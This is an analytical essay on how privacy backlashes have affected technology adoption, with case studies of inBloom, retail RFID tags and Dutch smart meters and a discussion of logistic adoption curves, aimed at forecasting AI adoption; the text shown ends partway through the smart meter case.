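# How Privacy Backlashes Have Slowed New Technologies, and What That Implies for Forecasts of AI Adoption

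## What a privacy backlash is and how its effect on adoption can be measured

New technologies that collect personal information have often met organised objection during their introduction, and occasionally the objectors have won outright. For example, inBloom, an American non-profit, set out to store school pupils' records from many states in one place for teachers and approved software companies to use. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation put in $100 million. By January 2013 inBloom counted nine states with more than 11 million pupils (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017, *The Legacy of inBloom*). Parents feared that companies would get hold of their children's grades, health records and disciplinary records, and most of the states backed away within the year. In spring 2014 the New York legislature barred the state from passing identifiable pupil data to such a service, and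 that April inBloom announced its closure (Herold, 2014, *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns*).

A privacy backlash is organised or widespread objection to a technology because of the personal information it collects or exposes. Objections about price or health do not count, though they often appear in the same campaign. The campaign group EPIC, which had given evidence on inBloom in Colorado, used the term in the title of its notice of the student data firm's closure, *Amid Privacy Backlash, Student Data Firm Dissolves* (2014). A rollout is the planned introduction of a technology to its intended users, and diffusion, or adoption, is its spread through a population over time. inBloom had a rollout but hardly any diffusion. A veto point is a body, such as a court, a chamber of parliament or a regulator, that can stop a rollout by itself. The New York legislature was a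 veto point for inBloom, as the Dutch Senate was for compulsory smart meters in 2009.

Many of these disputes are about whether a scheme includes people by default unless they refuse (opt-out) or only if they agree (opt-in). By the end of 2013, about 40 New York school districts had formally asked to opt out of inBloom, even though leaving could cost them federal grant money.

### The adoption curve

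Plotted against time, the share of possible users who have a technology usually traces an S: slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard formula for this adoption curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the highest share it ever reaches. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption is half the ceiling and growing fastest, and the speed r sets how steep the climb is. Long before t0, the exponential term is very large and adoption is close to zero. At t0 the term equals 1, so adoption is K/2. Long afterwards the term is close to zero, so adoption is close to K.

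The economist Zvi Griliches was among the first to apply the curve to technology. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted it to the spread of a higher-yielding seed across American farming districts. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained how to read the speed. With time in years, a speed of 1 means that adoption climbs from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling in four years, and a speed of 0.5 means it takes eight. Ceilings also differed a good deal. Most of the Corn Belt planted nearly all its corn land with hybrids, but the dry western fringe levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent, because the seed was profitable there only on better or irrigated land. Griliches warned that a ceiling can move, for instance when better seed arrives.

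A backlash can act on the curve in four ways:

- Delay: adoption follows much the same path, but later. The midpoint moves to the right and the ceiling stays put.
- Redesign: the maker or the lawmaker changes the product or its rules to meet the objection, for instance by storing less data. The curve may barely move, but people are adopting a different thing.
- Lower ceiling: some people, places or uses never come in, and K falls.
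- Cancellation: the rollout ends, and adoption stays near zero or drops back to it.

These effects overlap in practice, since a delay is often the time a redesign takes. A backlash might also slow adoption that starts on schedule. This counts as a delay too, because adoption reaches a given level years later than it would have otherwise.

Each effect is a gap between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what adoption would have been without the backlash. Nobody observes the counterfactual, and early figures are a poor guide to it. Take an invented technology with a ceiling of 80 percent, a speed of 0.5 and a midpoint ten years after launch, and suppose that a backlash either delays it by two years or cuts its ceiling in half:

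| Years after launch | No backlash | Two-year delay | Ceiling halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| 14 | 70% | 58% | 35% |
| 20 | 79% | 79% | 40% |

The two kinds of damage look nearly the same at year 10, but by year 20, one technology has fully recovered and the other has lost half its market.

This is a general problem with young technologies. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) derives a bound for the Bass model, which is closely related to the logistic but separates people who adopt on their own initiative from people who copy others. To estimate the size of the eventual market, N, a forecaster needs at least on the order of N^(2/3) adopters, or about 10,000 in a market of a million. Where copying drives adoption, that means waiting at least two-thirds of the way to the point of fastest growth. Forecasts made earlier can be far off.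 In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve fitted to early solar sales missed later sales by 47 percent on average, compared with 16 percent for the best model tested, which represented the choices of individual households.

Business use of AI does not yet fit the S-shape well either. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly survey figures on companies' AI adoption, from 2017 to 2025. It estimated a speed of 0.25, or sixteen years to go from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling by Griliches's measure. The curve explained only 70 percent of the variation, and the paper treats 0.25 as a lower bound for newer AI agents. It is therefore often too early to tell whether a recent backlash has lowered the ceiling or only delayed adoption.

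### Why a late date proves little

Comparing a technology's announced date with its actual arrival doesn't show how much a backlash delayed it, because projects run late for many reasons and announced dates tend to be optimistic. Late adoption also doesn't necessarily mean that users resisted. In Griliches's study of hybrid corn, Iowa farmers were planting hybrids in quantity by 1936, but farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia did so only after 1948. Good hybrids for the South did not exist until the mid-1940s, because seed companies had gone first to richer markets and southern research stations had produced little.

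*Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) warns against assuming that one event caused another just because it came first. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who thinks most fears about technology are inflated, was writing about people who blame violent video games for violence. The warning applies just as well to people who blame protesters for every delayed rollout. Three checks help avoid this mistake, and all three are applied to each case below.

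The most informative comparison is with a similar rollout that caused no controversy, such as the same technology in another country or a similar product that nobody protested against. Miller and Tucker (2008) made an unusually careful comparison of this kind in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*. About half of US states had laws restricting what hospitals could disclose about patients, and they compared the uptake of electronic medical records at 2,910 hospitals in states with and without such laws. They estimate that the laws cut adoption by 24 percent. They propose that electronic records are more useful when neighbouring hospitals can exchange them, and that the laws hindered this exchange. One hospital's adoption raised the probability that a neighbour would adopt by about 7 percent in states without the laws, but had almost no effect in states with them. They also found that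 the laws had no significant effect on the adoption of hospital software that gains nothing from exchange.

States with privacy laws were also richer and more populous, so Miller and Tucker controlled for those differences and used only the variation in laws that reflected local feeling about privacy. They measured that feeling by sign-ups to the national "Do Not Call" list and by opposition to identity cards. This method works only if public feeling affects hospitals solely through the law. A hospital in a privacy-minded state might hesitate to adopt even without a statute, in which case the 24 percent includes some direct effect of public opinion. The estimate also measures the effect of a law, which may differ from that of a protest. Still, few studies of privacy and adoption have evidence this good, and most of the seven cases rely on comparisons with a neighbouring country or a rival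 product.

The nearest comparison for inBloom is with commercial services that did similar work. According to Herold, when inBloom closed, Pearson's PowerSchool held records on roughly 13 million American schoolchildren, and a company called Clever said it was serving 15,000 districts. Parents had stopped one large, central and very visible scheme associated with Bill Gates, but schools still gave pupil data to outside companies.

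A second check is to list the other causes present at the time, and inBloom had many. Bulger and colleagues interviewed 18 people involved in the project or the fight over it. Software vendors disliked a system that put someone else between them and their customers' data, and one technical expert thought inBloom was already failing to win them over before the political fight ended it. The project had also gone through four sets of leaders, and its engineers had built it on a new kind of database that some observers considered unproven at that scale. In New York it was tied to the Common Core, a set of school standards under attack from left and right. In Jefferson County, Colorado, the school board that dropped inBloom had just been elected in a vote where a proposed tax increase had also caused anger. Bulger and colleagues nonetheless judge that hostility to the data collection would probably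 have blindsided the project however well it was managed. That seems right about the timing of the closure, since a legislature removed the last large partner, but it is much less clear whether inBloom would have thrived without the backlash.

The reasons decision-makers give also matter, though they can be self-serving. inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, blamed "generalized public concerns about data misuse" and wrote that winning public acceptance would take more time and resources than anyone could have foreseen. That explanation was convenient for him, because inBloom also had other troubles. In February 2026, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, dropped a planned link with Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras for police. Days earlier, a Super Bowl advertisement in which a network of Ring cameras finds a lost dog had set off a public outcry about surveillance.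 Ring said only that the link would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). The advertised feature had nothing to do with Flock, and neither company mentioned the outcry. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a long-standing critic of Ring, mentioned it in *Markey Statement on End of Amazon Ring and Flock Partnership* (2026).

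Given the timing, the outcry probably played a part, but a company has little to gain from admitting that protest influenced its decision, and a campaigning senator has a strong incentive to claim that it did. Statutes, court rulings and regulators' orders are better evidence than press statements because they are legally binding and usually include the reasons for the decision.

### Two views of why fears fade

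Public alarm about a new technology usually dies down, and researchers disagree about why. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn gave one explanation in *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF is a Washington policy institute that says its mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation, and it generally opposes restrictive rules on technology.

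ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015) describes the four stages of Castro and McQuinn's cycle. In "Trusting Beginnings" few people have the technology and few worry about it. Then privacy advocates raise the alarm, and in "Rising Panic" journalists and politicians spread it until fear peaks. During "Deflating Fears" people get to know the product and its benefits, and by "Moving On" the great majority no longer believe the warnings. Castro and McQuinn think the panic does damage in the meantime, because alarmed consumers hold back from useful products and alarmed politicians obstruct or neglect them. They cite a poll in which seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, as well as American delays over smart meters and electronic identification.

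The evidence for this cycle is thinner than the diagram suggests. Polls measure what people say they will do, and Castro warned policymakers at the launch event against reading too much into polls on privacy, as ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015) recounts. For RFID tags, the small radio labels that shops attach to goods, Castro's slides, *The Sky is Not Falling* (2015), chart the number of press articles about privacy. That number can fall because people have stopped worrying, but also because the maker changed the product or gave up on it. The historical cases are photography, the transistor and RFID, as listed in Thierer's friendly review on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *New ITIF Study on "Privacy Panics"* (2015). All three technologies survived, so a cycle based on them was bound to end with people moving on. Thierer's complaint was that the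 report never specifies what privacy harm would be serious enough to justify alarm.

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) applied the same four stages to generative AI and reached the same policy conclusion, urging policymakers to pause any new rules aimed at the technology.

Privacy advocates accept that fears about new technologies fade, but they credit protest for this. In *Panic in Privacy City*, published on the website of New Zealand's privacy regulator, Tim Henwood (2015) argues that each scare pushes later products towards better privacy, and that warnings help a society arrive at laws and habits most people can live with. On this account, adoption eventually reaches a high level because products are redesigned, and a product that had ignored its critics would have stalled. Henwood also gives little evidence, beyond a demonstration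 in which researchers hacked a Jeep.

inBloom's aftermath offers something to both. State legislators introduced more than 400 bills on pupil data, and by January 2017 an industry privacy pledge had 323 signatories, much as Henwood would expect. Meanwhile schools went on buying data systems, piecemeal and from private companies whose workings were less open to inspection than inBloom's had been.

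The two views differ on the order of events. If alarm subsides while a product goes on collecting the same data under the same rules, Castro and McQuinn have the better explanation. Henwood's is better if alarm subsides only after somebody has changed the product or the law, although even then the change may not be what calmed people. The seven cases allow a rough test.

### How the cases were chosen

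Those cases are RFID tags in shops, smart electricity meters, camera glasses, DNA databases, contact-tracing apps, facial recognition, and chatbots and AI assistants. Each met organised opposition on privacy grounds during its rollout, and each has enough public records (launch dates, votes, rulings, sales or user numbers) to compare plans with outcomes.

Choosing famous controversies biases the sample towards large effects, whereas ITIF's choice of technologies that survived biases its sample towards small ones. A list of famous controversies leaves out technologies that gathered just as much personal information without a fight, such as PowerSchool, with its 13 million pupils. It also leaves out small protests that went nowhere and that nobody wrote up. So even if four of the seven technologies suffered a serious delay, a new technology would not necessarily have a four in seven chance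 of one. Those odds would apply, at best, to a technology that already faces a prominent campaign, and a forecaster would still have to estimate how likely such a campaign is.

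## RFID tags in shops

In the early 2000s, many retailers hoped that RFID (radio-frequency identification) tags would replace the barcode. Protests against the tags in shops faded more than fifteen years ago, long enough to see how adoption went afterwards. The tags spread years later than analysts had forecast, but manufacturers now ship tens of billions of them a year. The protests therefore did not stop the technology, though they may have delayed it. Tags were also expensive and unreliable at the time, so separating these causes takes some care.

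### Why a number on each item caused alarm

Out-Law's *Tesco using RFID tags to track shoppers; MP wants regulation* describes an RFID tag as a microchip with a tiny antenna that passes the chip's data to a reader, usually from no more than a few feet away. Shops use passive tags, which have no battery. The antenna collects enough energy from the reader's radio waves to run the chip, which sends back its stored number. Unlike a barcode scanner, which needs a line of sight to each code, the reader can count a whole rack of suits in one pass.

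A barcode identifies a type of product, so every packet of the same razor blades has the same code. The tags that retailers were preparing to test in 2003 held a 96-bit number, as Kelly (2003) reported in Supermarket News. That is enough to give every packet its own number. The Auto-ID Center, a research group at MIT with about 100 large companies as partners, had developed the system and called the number the Electronic Product Code.

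A tag on a pallet goes no further than the warehouse, but a tag on a sweater goes home with the buyer and, unless somebody removes or disables it, keeps responding to any reader that comes near. The tag need not hold any personal information. CNET's *RFID tags* describes a hypothetical case in which the clothing chain Gap links a sweater's number to the credit card that paid for it, then greets the customer by name on the next visit. The shop's database makes that link, so it did not help much when companies said their tags held only a product number.

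The industry replied that nobody would pay for such a system. RFID Journal's *A Setback for RFID?* (2003), an editorial in the main trade publication, put the cost of equipping Benetton's shops to recognise customers at $10 million or more, with no obvious return. The argument was fair at the time, but it depended on RFID readers staying expensive.

### The protests of 2003 and 2004

On 11 March 2003 the chipmaker Philips announced that it would ship 15 million tags that year for clothes in Benetton's Sisley range. The chips would stay active after the sale so that shops could track returns, according to RFID Journal's *Benetton to Tag 15 Million Items*. A Philips manager called the project "not a pilot, but a true rollout throughout all stores" (SecureIDNews, *Philips' RFID technology tracks Benetton clothing across the globe*).

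Within days a group called CASPIAN (Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering) was calling for a worldwide boycott of Benetton. Its founder, Katherine Albrecht, had first campaigned against supermarket loyalty cards, without much success. On 4 April Benetton announced that it was only analysing the technology. A spokesman then said that the company had bought just 200 chips (Chai and Shim, *Benetton takes stock of chip plan*, 2003). He said it had needed to clarify its plans because financial markets were worried about the technology's cost. But sources in Italy told the trade press that Benetton feared the boycott threat would make investors sell. In fact the shares rose from $13.42 to $15.04 between the Philips announcement and 11 April, according to RFID Journal's *Behind the Benetton Brouhaha* (2003).

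The communication scholar Jordan Frith writes in *Radio-Frequency Identification* that the protests worked and the trial ended. Mauro Benetton, the group's marketing director, denied this, insisting in RFID Journal's *Benetton Explains RFID Privacy Flap* (2003) that "we never stopped the test". By his account, Philips had confused a test with a rollout and had also said the group had 5,000 shops when it had about 1,800. He was not neutral, since he was also president of the firm making the labels. Still, the figure of 200 chips suggests that there was no rollout for the protest to stop. The protest probably did affect the design. Benetton had liked the idea of leaving tags in clothes so that a washing machine could read how to wash them, but by June he was promising to remove them for any customer who asked.

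The next dispute involved cameras at a Cambridge store where Tesco, the British supermarket chain, was testing tags on packets of Gillette Mach3 razor blades. The Guardian, alerted by Albrecht, found that lifting a packet off the shelf triggered one camera and that a second photographed the shopper at the till, so that security staff could compare the pictures. Tesco said the aim was to provide stock information, but the store's manager had already described giving the police photographs of a thief, according to the version of the story in the Taipei Times (2003).

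On 12 August CASPIAN (2003) called for a worldwide boycott of Gillette, and the Cambridge trial ended that month. *Tesco Continues Item Level Trials* (SecureIDNews, 2003) reports that campaigners claimed a victory, while Tesco said the trial "came to a natural end". Tesco continued a separate test of tags on DVDs at another store, without cameras. *Big Brother at the supermarket till?* (Wilson, 2005) reports that by January 2005 Tesco was tagging DVDs and CDs in Leicester, and CASPIAN was urging a boycott of Tesco itself. At most, the protest ended Tesco's use of cameras with the tags.

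The best-known retreat came in July 2003, when Walmart and Gillette confirmed they had cancelled a "smart shelf" test in Brockton, Massachusetts. The shelf would have monitored tagged razors to measure buying patterns and spot thefts. Both companies told Kelly they wanted to concentrate on warehouses and pallets. Days earlier, dozens of Auto-ID Center documents marked "confidential" had turned up on the center's own website, describing how to ease consumers' worries about privacy. Albrecht's group treated the cancellation and the documents' appearance as proof of public doubts.

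Wal-Mart's explanations were not entirely consistent. Packaging World's *RFID* reports that the company said it had never agreed to the in-store test. Snopes, the fact-checking site, also quotes its spokesman as saying that the shelf "was never completely installed". The trial's end is often attributed to technical and organisational hurdles, but that explanation came from Brett Kinsella of Sapient, an IT consultancy, in CIO's *The RFID Imperative*, not from Wal-Mart.

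The dates give Kinsella some support. Roberti (2003) recalls in *The Shelved Shelf* that the test was due to start in January 2003 and that by March several postponements had frustrated Gillette executives. CASPIAN's campaign against Benetton began only in March, so it can't have caused the early delays. In a speech that June, Wal-Mart's chief information officer showed a box of tangled wires and components and said that each four-foot section of smart shelf needed one. Roberti edited RFID Journal and had reason to play down the protest, but he guessed that it might have contributed "to a small degree", since a low-priority test was not worth bad press, and that seems about right. He had also noted in April that Wal-Mart had publicly promised not to use RFID in its stores until it had dealt with consumers' privacy concerns.

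Metro, the German retail group, was more open, and named protest as its reason for giving up RFID loyalty cards. Since April 2003 its experimental supermarket in Rheinberg had issued about 10,000 cards containing the chips, which the store used to check customers' ages before showing them film trailers. Privacy activists organised a demonstration there for the end of February 2004, and Metro announced that it would replace the cards with barcoded ones. "With such an emotional debate going on, we said it's just not worth it," its spokesman said in *German chain kills RFID plan* (2004). Metro lost little by giving way, however, because a barcode could do the same job.

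Metro removed RFID from its loyalty cards but changed little else. It kept the tags on cream cheese, shampoo and razor blades, and still required its 100 main suppliers to tag pallets by November, according to SecureIDNews' *Future Store Keeps RFID Except in Loyalty Cards* (2004). Shoppers could use a machine at the exit to wipe the product code from a tag, but it could not erase the chip's own serial number. Activists pointed this out, and Metro said a later generation of chips would fix it.

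### Forecasts, prices and shipments

AMR Research, an analyst firm, once expected RFID to be in widespread use by 2008. By October 2007 it thought the industry needed about five more years of pilots, according to Supply Chain Digest's *RFID News* (2007). Price was the most discussed obstacle. Sarma (2001), in *Towards the 5¢ Tag*, put the cost of a tag at more than 50 cents and described manufacturing changes that could bring it down to five.

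In 2006 the average tag for individual items still cost 40 cents, compared with 18 cents for pallets and cases, according to *Item-Level RFID Tags Cost More than Expected* (Schuman, 2006). The 40-cent average includes robust tags for aircraft parts and other equipment, so a clothing label probably cost less. By 2010 the average was around 15 cents, and one supplier was quoting five or six cents for large orders, according to *Whither the Five-Cent Tag?* (RFID Journal, 2010). Kevin Ashton, who wrote that article, had run the Auto-ID Center and wanted to show that the five-cent target had been realistic, but the fall in price is not disputed.

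The use of clothing tags grew quickly after that. The market research firm IDTechEx estimated 3 billion clothing tags in 2014 and 3.75 billion in 2015, according to Electronic Products & Technology (2015). Even the 2015 figure was less than 15 percent of the clothes that shops could have tagged. Label & Narrow Web's *Passive RFID market experiences significant growth* (2014) noted that the growth IDTechEx reported that year came more than five years later than the industry had expected.

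The best series for later years comes from the RAIN Alliance, the trade body for ultra-high-frequency passive tags, the type clothes shops use. The series covers chips for all purposes, including parcels and hospital supplies. Members sold 15.4 billion chips in 2018, according to the alliance's *RAIN RFID Technology Growing Fast Across Many Markets* (2019). They shipped 44.8 billion in 2023, 52.8 billion in 2024 and 42.7 billion in 2025.

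The RAIN Alliance's 2024 total (RAIN Alliance, 2025) covers five manufacturers, but its 2025 total covers four, leaving out Shanghai Fudan. This makes little difference. Taylor (2025), in *52.9 Billion UHF RFID Endpoint ICs Shipped*, estimates that the American firm Impinj shipped about 26.8 billion chips in 2024, and ABI Research's *2025 Was a Difficult Year for UHF RFID* puts the Dutch firm NXP's shipments at 25.1 billion. That leaves about 0.9 billion for the other manufacturers, including Fudan. Even if Fudan had shipped all of those, the fall would still be about 18 percent, compared with 19 percent on the published totals.

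ABI Research explains the fall by weak retail demand, American tariffs and customers who had overstocked in 2024. It also estimates that NXP's shipments halved, partly because of a patent dispute with Impinj. Privacy isn't on its list. Forecasts have nonetheless missed badly in these quiet years, in both directions:

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion tags on clothes and shoes in 2020 | 2014 | 15.4 billion chips for all uses in 2018 |
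| 38 billion chips in 2023 | 2022 | 44.8 billion |
| 64 billion chips in 2025 | 2025 | 42.7 billion |
| 88.5 billion chips in 2026 | 2022 | 42.7 billion a year earlier |

Both 2022 forecasts come from one VDC Research report that the RAIN Alliance commissioned, according to RFID Journal's *Shipment of RAIN RFID Tag Chips Surged to 44.8 Billion in 2023* (2024). Shipments would have to more than double in a single year to meet the forecast for 2026. As late as March 2025, the alliance itself still expected the 64 billion, according to RFID Journal's *RAIN Alliance Report Finds 2024 Tags Sales Approached 53 Billion*. Within a year, the outcome was a third lower, with no protest to blame. The industry's forecasts miss by large margins even without protests, so its missed dates in the 2000s are weak evidence of a privacy effect.

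### Two comparisons

Marks & Spencer, the British clothing and food chain, removed most of the grounds for privacy objections before it tried item tagging. It announced its trial days after Benetton's statement in April 2003 and consulted three privacy groups, including CASPIAN. *U.K. Trial Addresses Privacy Issue* (RFID Journal, 2003) describes the trial, which began in October with men's suits, shirts and ties at one store. The tag was on a cardboard label hanging from the garment, which customers cut off and threw away. The shop gave buyers a leaflet and kept no record of which customer had bought which numbered item. Staff wheeled the reader around on a cart, so no readers were hidden in shelves.

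CASPIAN praised these precautions but still denounced the trial as a "dangerous precedent". Marks & Spencer nevertheless extended it to nine stores in 2004, for suits only, and announced in February 2005 that 53 of its roughly 400 stores would join in spring 2006. With tags, counting the stock of one department in a big store took one hour a week instead of up to eight, according to RFID Journal's *Marks & Spencer to Extend Trial to 53 Stores* (2005). The company said customers hardly noticed the labels. Marks & Spencer was still using item tags about a decade later, when GS1 UK's *RFID is set to take off in UK apparel market* listed it among the leading British retailers doing so.

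Marks & Spencer was willing to use the tags and its project was privacy-friendly, but planning the expansion from one store to 53 still took two and a half years. The company had to test whether tags worked in the rain or on tightly packed rails, and it chose suits and bras because they come in many sizes (48 per style for bras) and justify the expense. So a few years of slow progress was normal even without a fight over privacy. However, Marks & Spencer may have been so careful because it had seen what happened to Benetton, which makes the comparison imperfect.

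Wal-Mart's pallet programme shows how RFID fared where shoppers had little to object to. In 2003 the company told its top 100 suppliers to tag the cases and pallets they sent to its distribution centres, and it planned to have readers in all 103 centres by 2005. Suppliers paid for the tags and saw little benefit. The top 100 never did more than tag cartons for a handful of centres, and the programme died within a few years, according to Supply Chain Digest's *As RFID Mounts Something of a Comeback in Retail* (2020). The article attributes the failure to cost, technical trouble and Wal-Mart's own missteps, and says it set RFID back by many years. Since this project stalled despite the backing of the world's largest retailer and little privacy opposition, the slow progress of item tags, which are more expensive and more difficult, is not surprising.

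A comparison of Europe and the United States supports the same conclusion. CIO magazine noted at the time that Metro and Tesco were well ahead of American retailers in their trials, although Europe had stricter privacy laws and at least as many protesters.

### Why the protests faded

Frith observes that public interest in RFID faded as shops adopted it. Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007, when few shops had tags, and interest had almost vanished by the time clothes shops were tagging in earnest. He offers two possible reasons. One is that phones, browsers and payment cards now reveal so much that a tag on a shirt seems minor by comparison. The other is that the protests frightened companies into better habits, which would explain the lack of a major RFID scandal in shops. He doesn't claim to know which is right, and says only that the protests "possibly" slowed RFID in retail.

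The order of events somewhat favours his second reason, and Henwood's view that protest improves products, over the privacy panic cycle. By September 2003 the Auto-ID Center had adopted three rules: tell shoppers about tags and readers, let them disable tags free of charge, and don't link a tag's number to personal information without consent. Wal-Mart had proposed a "kill" command to disable tags permanently at the till, according to *Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries* (Roberti, 2003). When Wal-Mart started tagging jeans and underwear in 2010, the tags were removable. All of this came before or during the decline in alarm. However, Wal-Mart's pallet programme collapsed in the same years, which left protesters with a much less threatening target and may have mattered just as much.

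### How much delay was due to privacy

AMR originally forecast item tagging for 2008, but in 2015 tags had still reached under 15 percent of their most promising market, which made them at least seven years late. Price and poor performance account for most of this delay. If a shop would have waited until about 2010 for cheap tags anyway, a protest that put it off in 2004 did not delay it further. Protests could delay only retailers that were otherwise ready to use tags, and Marks & Spencer, which was ready, went ahead.

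It is conceivable that the protests caused no delay. For an upper limit, suppose that without them Benetton and Wal-Mart would have run serious shop trials from 2003, and that both had to start from scratch later. They would then have lost roughly the two and a half years that Marks & Spencer needed, and part of that would have overlapped with the wait for cheaper tags. The protests could also have delayed adoption indirectly, because tag prices fell as volumes rose and cancelled projects meant fewer orders. But the lost orders were small. Benetton's 15 million tags would have been half a percent of the clothing tags in use in 2014.

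A reasonable estimate is therefore that the backlash delayed tags on clothing by zero to two years, and probably by less than one. For groceries the estimate is close to zero, because in 2003 Roberti already thought that tags on most grocery items were at least a decade away. These estimates are judgements, since nobody has compared matched groups of retailers as Miller and Tucker did with hospitals. The backlash had a much clearer effect on design. It helped to make removable labels and the kill command normal, led Metro to drop the chips from its loyalty cards, and probably led Tesco to remove the cameras from its razor shelf.

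### Tags on fresh food

Groceries are now getting RFID tags, about 22 years after the smart shelf. In October 2025 Walmart and the label maker Avery Dennison announced tags for meat, bakery and deli products, including a new design that works in cold, damp meat cases (Walmart, 2025). Staff can use the tags to check use-by dates, rotate stock and mark down food before it spoils. ABI Research expects Walmart's and Kroger's grocery projects to start scaling up at the end of 2026 and to need roughly ten billion tags between them.

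Shoppers and unions complain about surveillance in supermarkets, but their complaints concern devices other than RFID tags. The main grocery workers' union in the United States, United Food and Commercial Workers, wants limits on the electronic price labels that Walmart is installing in all its American stores. It argues that the labels could let shops set prices from shoppers' data (Food Trade News, *Walmart Expands Digital Shelf Labels Despite Growing Controversy*, 2026). Walmart's chief executive responded in September by pledging not to personalise prices (Williams, *Walmart pledges digital price tags won't personalize prices for shoppers*, 2026). In November the campaign group Fight for the Future criticised licence-plate readers in shop car parks, which it says nine of ten big chains use (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Digital rights group says 9 of 10 major retailers scan shoppers' license*, 2026).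 No organised campaign against RFID tags on food appears to have emerged by early December 2026.

Tags on food are unlikely to provoke a privacy backlash, because most are thrown away with the packaging. Tags on clothes could, because people keep their clothes. The RAIN Alliance says that leading suppliers of phone chips are building tag readers into consumer handsets. In 2003 the industry's best argument against privacy fears was that readers were too expensive to put everywhere, and that argument will be hard to repeat once customers have readers in their phones.

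## Smart electricity meters

A smart meter records electricity consumption at short intervals, often every 15 minutes, and sends the readings to the grid company. It replaces a meter with a spinning disc that somebody reads perhaps once a year. Shoppers who disliked RFID tags could buy clothes elsewhere, but every home needs an electricity meter, and the local grid company usually decides which kind. Several governments wanted smart meters in nearly every home, so the arguments about privacy took place in parliaments and before regulators. After objections in the Netherlands, the Senate refused in April 2009 to pass a law that would have forced the meters on every household, and the rollout went ahead later on different terms.

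### What 15-minute readings reveal

Reading a meter every 15 minutes gives about 35,000 numbers a year, compared with one from a yearly reading. Each appliance draws power in its own pattern, so software can pick out individual appliances from a home's total if the readings are frequent enough.

In *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, the legal scholars Cuijpers and Koops (2012) review what researchers had inferred from meter readings. Readings taken every few seconds or minutes can distinguish a coffee machine from a toaster or a washing machine, and can even show which television channel is on, at least during a long film. Hourly or quarter-hourly readings show the household's routine and perhaps something about its appliances. Daily readings still show when people are away and give some idea of how many are at home. Cuijpers and Koops add that the timing of consumption could indicate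 that a family is observing Ramadan or getting up for morning prayers, and that a burglar would find the data useful. They also cite a German draft report claiming that readings every four hours reveal exactly when a person sleeps and cooks, though such readings seem too infrequent to give exact cooking times.

Smart meters reveal more about a household when they take readings more often. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours. In readings taken every ten seconds, it appears as a sudden jump of 2,000 watts. In a 15-minute reading, it looks the same as a 400-watt heater running for the whole quarter of an hour. The kettle is no longer recognisable, but a rise in use at half past six still shows that somebody got up then.

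According to Van Aubel and Poll's *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, the Dutch meter stores quarter-hourly electricity readings for ten days, daily readings for 40 days and monthly readings for 13 months, and the grid operator can collect these remotely. The meter also produces readings every ten seconds, but these are available only through a socket on the meter, for a device the household chooses to plug in.

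### The Dutch bills of 2008

The Dutch government began planning smart meters in 2006 to help the retail energy market run smoothly. To save energy, an EU directive that year required meters that show people their actual consumption. The government put its plans into two bills, the first of which reached the lower house in January 2008. The bills went well beyond the directive, which did not explicitly require smart meters or specify how detailed the readings should be.

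According to a government memorandum published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, grid operators would have had to install a remotely readable meter for every small customer. Refusing one would have been an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to 17,000 euros or up to six months in prison. The meter would have sent hourly gas readings and quarter-hourly electricity readings to the grid operator, to pass on to the energy supplier. The operator would also have been able to cut off a home's power remotely.

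In June 2008 the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised that the main bill broke the national data protection act, partly because it neither required consent nor gave another legal basis for processing the data. The minister then amended it so that suppliers would get hourly and quarter-hourly readings only with a customer's explicit consent. Suppliers would still receive daily readings automatically, and grid operators would receive all readings. The authority was satisfied, and in July the lower house passed both bills with little further debate about privacy.

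The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and commissioned Cuijpers and Koops to test the legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. This right is broader than data protection, since a company can follow data protection rules and still know too much about what happens in someone's home.

Cuijpers and Koops set out the test as four questions:

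1. Does the meter interfere with privacy?
2. If so, does the interference have a basis in law?
3. Does it serve one of the aims that Article 8 lists, such as the country's economic well-being or the prevention of crime?
4. Is it necessary in a democratic society?

They consider the first three easy to answer for smart meters. The fourth is harder because it has several parts. The measure must meet a pressing social need, go no further than that need requires, have no less intrusive alternative, and bring benefits in proportion to its harm.

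Their report, published in October 2008, found that the bills failed on the fourth question for three measures: the hourly and quarter-hourly readings sent to grid operators, the daily readings sent to operators and suppliers, and the compulsory installation. The main purpose was to save energy, but the government had no good evidence that people would save more by checking their consumption on a supplier's website than on a display in the hall, which would not require any data to leave the house. They considered greater efficiency for the energy companies a real benefit but not a pressing social need. They also found too little evidence of energy fraud to justify putting a remote off-switch in every home.

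Cuijpers and Koops quote two other lawyers, Rainer Knyrim and Gerald Trieb, who made a reasonable case for compulsory smart meters. They pointed out that nearly all studies found smart metering economically worthwhile only if the great majority of homes take part, and they thought a legal obligation was the safest basis for it. If that is right, compulsion is necessary. Cuijpers and Koops replied that someone would first have to check the studies, and that an economic gain does not automatically outweigh privacy at home. No court decided the question for the Dutch bills, so Cuijpers and Koops's conclusion was a legal opinion, and an organisation with a position in the dispute paid for it.

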